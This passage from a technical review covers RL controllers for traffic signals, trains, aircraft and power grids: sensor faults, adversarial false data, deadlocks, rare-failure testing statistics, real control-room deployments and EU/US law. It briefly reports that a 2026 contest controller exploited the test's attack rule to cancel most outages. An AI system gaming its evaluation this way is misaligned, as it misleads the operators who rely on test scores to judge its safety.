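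A signal controller may also have to work with faulty sensors. In one of Rodrigues and Azevedo's tests, each lane's sensor failed about 16% of the time, reporting the lane as empty. An RL controller trained with these faults had an average delay of 248 seconds, compared with 234 seconds for actuated control with working sensors. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the neural network during training so that it can't rely heavily on any one reading, reduced the RL controller's delay to 156 seconds.

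Later work suggests that such remedies do not carry over reliably. In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) tested 18 of them with two RL controllers on ten networks with one to 16 signals each. Sensor failures harmed performance less than noisy readings or a shorter sensor range did. But on several networks, the controller performed worse with even the best remedy for sensor failures than with no remedy.

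Delays in carrying out the controller's decisions did the most harm. Some real traffic signals count down before they change, so a phase chosen now may start 20 to 60 seconds later. If the controller decides every ten seconds, a 60-second countdown delays each choice by six decisions. Training under the delay alone helped little. The methods that worked well predicted the queues at the time the new phase would begin.

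Most of the successful remedies in these tests likewise estimated what had changed, such as the true reading behind a noisy one, rather than simply making the policy less sensitive. Real signal programs forbid some phase changes, so Al Rafi and colleagues also tried a safety filter that replaced a forbidden choice with the policy's best permitted one. It improved every method they added it to. They plan to add lane closures and combinations of faults, which a severe storm could easily cause.

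False data can do more damage than missing data. In *MDRC*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) altered the readings that reached signal controllers, either at random or in ways chosen to provoke bad decisions. On one 16-junction network based on Hangzhou, the average travel time was 407 seconds under fixed-time control, which ignores the sensors. With two learned controllers it was longer, between 425 and 568 seconds, under every kind of false data tested there.

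Max-pressure, a simple rule for controlling traffic signals, was less sensitive to false sensor readings. With random false readings on a 12-junction network based on Jinan, travel times ranged from 286 to 321 seconds under max-pressure, compared with 317 to 497 seconds under one of the learned controllers. Max-pressure has no learned weights for an attacker to exploit, although it still depends on its sensors.

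MDRC rebuilds the readings before they reach the controller. It uses a diffusion model, a neural network that removes noise step by step and has learned what traffic in several cities normally looks like. In the Hangzhou tests, it brought both learned controllers back below the fixed-time figure, to between 339 and 402 seconds. Across all the tests, Li and colleagues report that it reduced travel time by an average of 6.8% under false data and 12.8% under sensor loss. The 6.8% figure appears to be relative to an earlier defence, so the gain over no defence would be larger.

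The method relies on a separate detector to find the false data first. Li and colleagues applied it to every altered reading, so their results do not cover attacks that a detector would miss. A model of normal traffic might also "correct" genuine readings from a very unusual day, which would be a serious mistake in a rare emergency.

### How trains block each other

When a train breaks down, dispatchers must decide which other trains wait, which take another route, and in what order trains pass each junction. This problem is NP-complete, so finding the best solution for a large network can take too long.

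A poor decision in train rescheduling can cause a deadlock, which *Standardized feature extraction from pairwise conflicts applied to the train rescheduling problem* (2022) defines as two or more trains being unable to move because at least one other train is blocking each of them.

Suppose train A is due to use a stretch of single track from minute 10 to minute 20, and train B is due to enter from the other end at minute 21. A breaks down at minute 15 for 30 minutes. If B keeps to its timetable, the two trains end up facing each other and neither can continue. Other trains then fill the track behind them, making it harder to back out. If B waits for A to leave at minute 50, it runs about half an hour late, but both trains arrive.

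The safe rule is to keep the original order in which trains use each piece of track, however late they are. This prevents deadlocks but can cause unnecessary waiting. For example, if train A is due to use a single track before train B but breaks down well before reaching it, B has to wait even though it could have gone first.

### Planning and learning in the Flatland contest

Swiss Federal Railways and the contest platform AIcrowd developed Flatland, a simulator in which trains move along a grid of track and cannot reverse. *Flatland Competition 2020* (Laurent, Watson and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 contest, in which trains broke down at random for 20 to 50 steps. Controllers did not know how often this would happen. Entrants had eight hours of computing time to work through a series of increasingly large networks, so speed mattered as well as good decisions.

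| Entry | Method | Trains that arrived | Networks attempted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An_Old_Driver | Planning | 98.6% | 363 | 297.5 |
| JBR_HSE | RL | 78.5% | 336 | 214.2 |
| Netcetera | RL | 88.1% | 229 | 181.5 |
| MARMot-Lab-NUS | RL | 66.4% | 230 | 127.9 |

Netcetera's arrival rate is not directly comparable with JBR_HSE's, because JBR_HSE got further into the series and faced larger networks. Planning was clearly ahead of both. The winning entry worked as follows:

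1. It put the trains in order of priority and planned the quickest route for each one around the trains already planned.
2. It repeatedly replanned small groups of trains and kept any change that reduced total travel time.
3. After a breakdown, it kept the original order at each piece of track and then replanned only the trains affected.
4. On large networks, it planned some trains later, which also kept the tracks from filling up at the start.

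The leading RL entries also restricted how many trains could run at once. JBR_HSE trained a separate model to predict each train's probability of arriving, and at first let a train depart only if that probability was above 92%. MARMot-Lab-NUS allowed only one train at a time into each cluster of switches. Much of their protection against deadlocks therefore came from rules outside the RL policy.

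*Improving Sample Efficiency and Multi-Agent Communication in RL-based Train Rescheduling* (2020) raises another difficulty. Many RL methods learn a policy that chooses actions at random with certain probabilities. Unpredictability helps a patrol but not a train. If a train picks the right track 99% of the time at each of 20 switches, it has an 18% chance of making at least one mistake, and one mistake can cause a deadlock. The paper also suggests that trains could learn to negotiate which goes first at a bottleneck. In the contest, adding messages between trains improved JBR_HSE's controller more than any other change.

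### Learning when to hold a train

The most recent Flatland result comes from AI4REALNET (AI for REAL-world NETwork operation), the EU- and Swiss-funded project that also produced Tjhay and colleagues' work on corrupted grid measurements. In *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations*, Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues (2026) point out that each train departs only once but makes many routing decisions afterwards. A single policy therefore gets little practice at departures, although a badly timed departure can block the network. This is a small version of the rare-event problem. To address it, they train two policies, one to decide whether a train should depart or wait, and the other to decide whether a train on the track should follow its route, take another or stop.

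For both policies, a tree search generated examples of good decisions and the networks learned to copy them, rather than learning purely by trial and error. Some of the grid controllers described earlier learned the same way.

The tests covered five traffic levels, from 7 to 80 trains, with 50 episodes at each. With 80 trains, about half reached their destinations and no more than 5% ended in deadlock. Most of the others were cancelled, typically because the departure policy held them until too little time remained. The controller avoided a collapse by running fewer trains, much as a grid operator avoids one by shedding load. When the researchers replaced the departure policy with one that sent trains out as soon as possible, performance was similar with up to ten trains, but deadlocks became far more common in dense traffic.

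Castagna and colleagues report that nearly twice as many trains arrived with their controller as with the other methods, including the planner that won the contest in 2020. This does not mean learning has overtaken planning, because the planner was built for the contest conditions and the test differed from them. Castagna and colleagues ran every train at full speed, which put about 64 of the 80 on the track at once, compared with about 46 under the contest's mixed speeds. The planner still had the highest arrival rate with 7 or 10 trains.

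The tests also measure the effects of crowding more than those of severe breakdowns. As the number of trains rose, each train's chance of breaking down fell. If all the trains are running, the whole network has a breakdown about once every 77 to 90 steps at every level, and each lasts 20 to 50 steps. The tests don't cover a failure that closes a major junction for the whole day.

### Aircraft have to keep moving

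An air traffic controller can tell a pilot to slow down, turn, climb or circle, but not to stop. A reinforcement learning controller would observe the position, speed and heading of each nearby aircraft and choose among such instructions. Its reward would include a large penalty when two aircraft get too close and a small one for extra distance flown.

The required response grows quickly as time runs out. Suppose two aircraft are flying towards each other at the same height, each covering 8 nautical miles a minute, and must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart. If only one of them turns, and does so instantly, the smallest safe turn is:

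| Time until they would meet | Distance apart | Turn needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 80 nautical miles | 7° |
| 1 minute | 16 nautical miles | 36° |
| 30 seconds | 8 nautical miles | 77° |

A sharp turn is also more likely to bring the aircraft close to a third one. A safety filter for trains can fall back on stopping them, but one for aircraft needs a backup manoeuvre already checked against all the surrounding traffic. As on an overloaded grid, doing nothing is not a safe fallback.

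Flow management works over hours and has more options, because aircraft that have not taken off can wait at the gate. Suppose 40 aircraft an hour are due at an airport and a storm halves its landing rate to 20. If they all take off on time, 20 are circling after an hour, and the last of them has to wait another hour, perhaps longer than its fuel allows. Holding flights on the ground avoids this but wastes landing slots if the storm clears early.

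A reward that counts only minutes of delay penalizes a minute at the gate as much as a minute in the air, so it would undervalue holding flights on the ground. The robust routing method of Nilim and colleagues, covered earlier, handles the same uncertainty about storms without RL.

### Delay and collapse

The 200-metre lane in the earlier example took seven minutes to fill with cars. A signal controller that acts every ten seconds can make 42 decisions in that time. The final phase of Spain's 2025 blackout lasted 24 seconds, so a grid controller that acts every five minutes might not have made a single decision during it. Because congestion spreads more slowly, a traffic controller has time to recover from a wrong choice, and people have time to take over.

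Stopping is also a safe response for most road and rail vehicles, but it delays other traffic. A red light prevents a collision but lengthens the queue upstream, and a stopped train occupies track that others need. On a real railway, staff can usually clear a deadlock by moving a train back. Flatland does not allow this, so its deadlocks are harder to clear than real ones.

The studies differ in how well they measure failure of the whole network:

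| Study | Largest network | Main measure | Evidence of wider failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodrigues and Azevedo | 1 junction | Delay and travel time | None |
| Nguyen and colleagues (2025) | 21 junctions | Delay, travel time and queues | None |
| Nguyen and colleagues (2026) | 21 junctions | Travel time | Unfinished trips and vehicles unable to enter |
| Al Rafi and colleagues | 16 signals | Travel time | Number of vehicles served |
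| Li and colleagues | 192 junctions | Travel time | None |
| Laurent and colleagues | Hundreds of trains | Arrivals and time taken | Trains that never arrived |
| Castagna and colleagues | 80 trains | Arrivals | Deadlocked and cancelled trains |

Only the last study directly counts parts of the network that have stopped permanently. An average delay of 80 seconds could mean that every driver lost 80 seconds, or that most lost very little while one district was at a standstill. Road studies could distinguish these cases by reporting how many junctions had stopped traffic, and for how long.

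## What tests and field trials can show

Even with a good measure of failure, testers must decide how long to run a test. Comparing two controllers may take only a few dozen simulated weeks, but an operator about to hand over a real grid needs to know how often the controller will fail, which takes far longer to establish.

### How many quiet weeks are enough

Suppose a controller has the same probability p of failing in any week, and the weeks are independent. The chance of n weeks without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p, used earlier in robust planning, is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

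(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Ten years contain about 520 weeks, so showing that failures are rarer than once in ten years takes 3 × 520 = 1,560 weeks without one, or 30 years. A single failure during the trial raises the requirement by more than half:

| Failure rate to rule out | Weeks needed with no failures | Weeks needed with one failure |
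|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 156 | 247 |
| Once in ten years | 1,560 | 2,470 |
| Once in a hundred years | 15,600 | 24,700 |

No operator can wait 300 years, but a simulator can cover that period much faster. The 2026 contest controller that Krame Kadurha and colleagues built needed about 84 seconds of computing per simulated week, so 300 years (15,600 weeks) would take about 15 days.

That controller failed in 19 of its 208 final test weeks, or 9.1%. With so few weeks, the true rate under contest conditions could plausibly be from 6% to 14%. The 9.1% is not an estimate of how often the controller would black out a real grid, because the contest deliberately schedules outages very often and the controller had found a way to cancel most of them.

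A realistic estimate of a controller's failure rate must include how often each kind of outage happens and how often the controller fails after it. Suppose single outages happen once in 10 weeks and the controller fails after one in 1,000 of them, while double outages happen once in 500 weeks and the controller fails after one in five. The weekly failure rate is 0.0001 + 0.0004 = 0.0005, or about one failure in 38 years. Double outages cause four-fifths of the failures, although only one outage in 51 is a double. A test with only single outages would put the rate at about one failure in 190 years.

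### Reaching failures sooner

For a failure with a probability of one in a million per week, the 3/n rule requires 3 million failure-free weeks, which would take the contest controller about eight years of computing. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) argues that standard testing is so inefficient at detecting rare, catastrophic failures that it can create a false sense of safety. Testers have three main ways to speed up testing.

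The first is importance sampling, which works in testing much as it does in the training methods described earlier.

Splitting breaks a rare failure into less rare stages. Suppose a line overloads in one week out of 100, a second line then trips in one case out of 100, and the grid then collapses in one case out of 100. The tester proceeds as follows:

1. Simulate 10,000 weeks. About 100 of them reach an overload, and the tester saves the state of the grid at that moment.
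2. Start 10,000 new runs from the saved states, each with different random events from then on. About 100 reach a second trip.
3. Save those states and start another 10,000 runs. About 100 end in collapse.

The estimate is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million, after 30,000 runs. Its typical error would be about 17% if all the runs were independent, and plain simulation would need about 34 million weeks to be as accurate. In practice the error is larger, because runs that start from the same saved state resemble one another. Splitting also depends on failures building up in stages, so it works for a cascade of overloads but is little help when a hijacked control signal causes a blackout in one step.

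The third way is to search for failures directly, for example with a learned adversary. This is difficult with a good controller, which fails too rarely for the search to learn where to look. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* uses data from weaker versions of the same agent, which fail more often, and concentrates the tests on situations like those where they failed. The paper reports tests on simulated driving and a simulated humanoid robot. The method depends on the final version failing in roughly the same situations as the weaker ones, so it could miss a weakness that appeared late in training.

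In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Feng and colleagues applied a related idea to self-driving cars. They trained simulated drivers to create dangerous situations for the car under test, using only the moments that mattered for safety. This made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast as it is with ordinary simulated driving. A grid simulator could use the same approach by training an adversary only on the steps in which a line is close to its limit.

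### Finding a failure is not measuring its frequency

A search for failures shows that a controller has a weakness, but the share of tests that fail is not the real failure rate. Suppose a search runs 1,000 tests and the controller fails 40 of them. If each failing situation is 1,000 times as common in the tests as in reality, the estimated real failure rate is 40 × 0.001 / 1,000, or one in 25,000, rather than the 4% from a simple count.

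The same caution applies to a search that finds no failures. The 3/n limit assumes that the tests are a random sample of real conditions, and a search is not. So 1,000 failed attempts to break a controller do not show that its failure rate is below 0.3%, because the search may have been too weak to find any failures.

*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) uses RL to do the estimation, with algorithms that resemble policy gradient and value-based methods. The system being tested need not use RL. Such an estimate can still be too low. For example, if the altered simulations concentrate on storms and the controller also fails in heatwaves, the heatwave failures are barely counted. The results don't reveal this error, because the storm failures agree closely with one another and the margin of error looks small.

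For equipment faults and weather, an operator needs to know how often the controller fails in order to compare it with existing practice. For a deliberate attack, one reproducible failure is enough to worry about, since an attacker could run the same search for failures. After fixing a weakness, designers need new test scenarios, because the old ones have become part of the controller's training.

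### Measures of robustness and recovery

Tjhay and colleagues, whose experiments with false measurements appeared earlier, also proposed a set of scores for grid controllers. To measure robustness, they compare each run with an identical run without false readings and record:

- the reward lost
- how many decisions changed, and how different the new actions were
- how long the grid stayed in operation
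- the reward earned per action, which falls if the controller makes needless changes

Some of these scores correspond to properties in ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard on the robustness of neural networks. The standard covers whether a system's output stays consistent when its input varies and whether the system avoids failure states.

To measure resilience, they follow the reward over time. They record how long it falls after a disturbance, how long it takes to recover, and the total gap between the disturbed and undisturbed runs. The results are averages over 35 episodes of up to 28 days:

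| Source of false readings | Steps of decline | Steps of recovery | Reward gap per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 20% chance of a new fault per step | 479 | 527 | 47 |
| Random, 40% chance | 436 | 481 | 146 |
| Small calculated changes | 476 | 467 | 10 |
| Learned interference | 424 | 518 | 109 |

The learned interference reduced survival by far the most, but its recovery scores are similar to the others', and its reward gap is smaller than the gap for random faults at 40%. This is probably because a blackout ends the episode, so the scores cover only the period when the grid was still running, and a controller that collapses early has less time to accumulate a gap. The recovery scores also measure recovery of the controller's reward, not restoration of supply to customers.

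Recovery time does distinguish learned interference from random faults. Tjhay and colleagues measured how long the grid's state took to return towards what it would have been without false readings. This took 1,057 steps, or almost four days, under learned interference and 331 steps under random faults at 20%.

The reward gap also follows no pattern as random faults become more common. It is 47, 146, 55, 111 and 78 at fault chances of 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. With 35 episodes, small differences on this score probably mean little. Tjhay and colleagues set no pass mark for any of the scores and leave it to future work with grid operators to decide what a controller must achieve before anyone certifies it.

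### Errors that more runs cannot remove

The 3/n limit applies only to the simulated world that produced the n runs. Suppose a controller completes 15,600 simulated weeks without a failure, which appears to rule out a failure rate above one per century. If the simulator cannot represent a kind of voltage collapse that would cause the controller to fail once every 50 years, the true rate is at least twice that limit. A million more simulated weeks without a failure would push the limit further below the true rate.

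A simulator with accurate physics can still miss failures if its list of events is incomplete. If it never simulates the loss of two lines on the same pylons, it cannot show how the controller copes when a storm brings those pylons down. Replaying real disturbances or testing the controller in another team's simulator can expose some of these gaps, but neither can reveal an event that everyone has overlooked.

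A large number of scenarios may also contain very little variety. Diao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced an RL controller called Grid Mind and tested it on a 14-node grid in tens of thousands of scenarios, with promising results. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control* (2020) later re-examined the experiment. Each action chose one of five voltage settings for each of five generators, which gives 3,125 combinations. The controller had learned just two of them, and these two worked in every scenario. The large number of scenarios is therefore weak evidence of how the controller would do when neither combination worked.

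Knowing the test's rules creates another kind of error. The 2026 contest entry exploited the test's attack rule, so running it for longer would only have repeated the benefit. Reusing test scenarios has a similar but milder effect. The team ran 33 evaluations of 14 controller variants on the same 208 validation weeks, so the best variant's score may have been partly luck. The contest organisers guarded against this by holding back a separate set of weeks for the final test.

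### Controllers in real control rooms

The road and rail results in the previous section came from simulators. Some field experience comes from power grids, but little of it involves RL, and none of the accounts below describes a severe emergency.

At least one power grid control centre has installed an RL prototype. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* describes the system, which is at the Jiangsu Electric Power Company, part of China's State Grid. It exchanges data with the company's energy management system every five minutes and takes less than 20 milliseconds to choose settings that keep voltages in range and reduce energy losses. It was trained offline, then periodically trained further online. On the project page *Grid Mind*, Duan, one of the developers, describes the technology as a way to support operators, which suggests that people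 still made the final decisions.

The evidence from Jiangsu consists of numerical studies on snapshots of the actual grid. These are a clear advance on studies of a 14-node test grid because they include the company's own power flows and equipment. But each test covers only one decision at one moment, so it does not show whether a series of such decisions would keep the grid running through the hours after a major line trips. The paper's abstract does not include the length of the deployment or any emergency during it.

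The Dutch grid operator TenneT uses a tool called GridOptions, which recommends topology actions for the following day. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, explain that it uses search and optimisation, not RL. The first version covers nine substations on a congested part of the 110-kilovolt grid. It works in three main stages:

1. It calculates the flows for every permitted layout at every time step, including the flows after each single outage, with simplified physics.
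2. It keeps the layouts that stay within limits for longest, and finds the best sequences of them for many different trade-offs between low line loading and few switching actions.
3. It checks 20 to 30 varied plans in the full simulator that TenneT's operators already use, and displays them for an operator to choose from.

Relatively simple plans often cut the loading of congested lines by 10–20%. But the full calculation took too long, and operators would have had to study unfamiliar plans every day. TenneT's first deployment therefore used a fixed shortlist of plans, which the team would update perhaps once a month. A fixed shortlist is sensible for daily congestion, but in a rare emergency it has the same weakness as the shortened action lists described earlier.

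Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested GridOptions with its eight users, all senior operators. All eight completed the assigned tasks, four of them without help. They rated their trust in AI tools at 69 out of 100, and the three who attended a second session reported almost no workload. The evaluation did not include a case in which the tool gave poor advice, so it does not show whether the operators would notice a bad plan, especially under pressure.

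Switzerland has gone further towards automatic control. Its grid operator, Swissgrid, corrects gaps between generation and consumption by activating control energy, which is extra or reduced output that it buys from power stations and other suppliers. Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* describes how an AI system for this task began as an advisory tool that operators hardly used, partly because using it took so much time. Swissgrid at one point brought in interns to increase its use. Between January and May 2025, the company turned the tool into an autopilot that decides how much control energy the grid needs, picks the cheapest offers and activates them without waiting for approval. Operators check the results regularly. Steiner calls the tool AI but does not say that it uses RL.

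| System | Uses RL | Acts or advises | Time in use | Severe event reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiangsu prototype | Yes | Appears to advise | Not stated | None |
| TenneT GridOptions | No | Advises | In the control room by 2025 | None |
| Swissgrid autopilot | Not stated | Acts | Since the first half of 2025 | None |

These cases seem typical. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* finds that the first AI tools in transmission control rooms still only provide context and recommendations. NESO, Britain's system operator, reviewed tools that optimise grid topology and found trials promising but still confined to test environments or limited control-room support. A few operators were in the early stages of using machine learning for this, while the most mature products relied on linear formulas for power flow.

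By the 3/n rule, such experience can prove little about rare events. Swissgrid (2026) still described the autopilot as in use in February 2026, about 38 weeks after the end of May 2025. Even if no failures occurred in those weeks, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be 3/38 per week, or about one failure every 13 weeks. Field use does show, for example, whether the data arrive on time and whether staff trust the tool. Running the same controller on many grids would accumulate weeks of experience faster, but those weeks would not be independent, because a shared software fault could affect all the grids at once.

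An operator can also run a controller in the background, recording what it would have done without letting it act. This is safe and uses real data, but the operators' decisions still control the grid, so the recording cannot show what the controller's own choices would have caused. Finding that out requires a simulator, with the same gaps as before.

### Legal duties in Europe and the United States

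The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it is used as a safety component in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and ensure that the systems are accurate, robust and secure.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties, which were due to begin in August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for infrastructure systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need third-party safety checks. Systems in service before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. For learned controllers, the exemption may depend on whether retraining counts as a significant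 change.

The regulation also narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI used only to optimise performance, improve efficiency or automate a task, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, before the regulation was adopted, classify a system that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk. A system that warns a grid control room of a possible outage is not high-risk under the guidelines, because the operator decides what to do and Commission officials reason that a false warning does not itself cause an outage. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), cameras and other AI systems that guard the perimeter of electricity sites are high-risk, but tools used only for cybersecurity are not. The infrastructure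 rules apply only if an organisation using the system has been designated a critical entity by its government.

On this reading, the high-risk rules would probably cover an RL controller that switched lines on its own, because a blackout can endanger people. This would probably hold even if its maker described it as a tool for optimising flows. An adviser like GridOptions would probably be exempt from these rules. The guidelines are not binding, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

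The law does not specify how much testing is enough. Tjhay and colleagues point out that the Act requires robustness but gives no method for measuring it, and the 2026 regulation cites late technical standards as one reason for the delay. A provider therefore has no official figure to compare with the 1,560 failure-free weeks.

In the United States, the duty rests mainly on the companies that own and run the grid. After the 2003 blackout, Congress made the reliability standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) enforceable. These standards require operators to keep the grid within its limits, whether a person or a program chooses the action. NERC's cybersecurity standards also cover equipment whose failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes, which would probably include a controller that can switch lines every five minutes.
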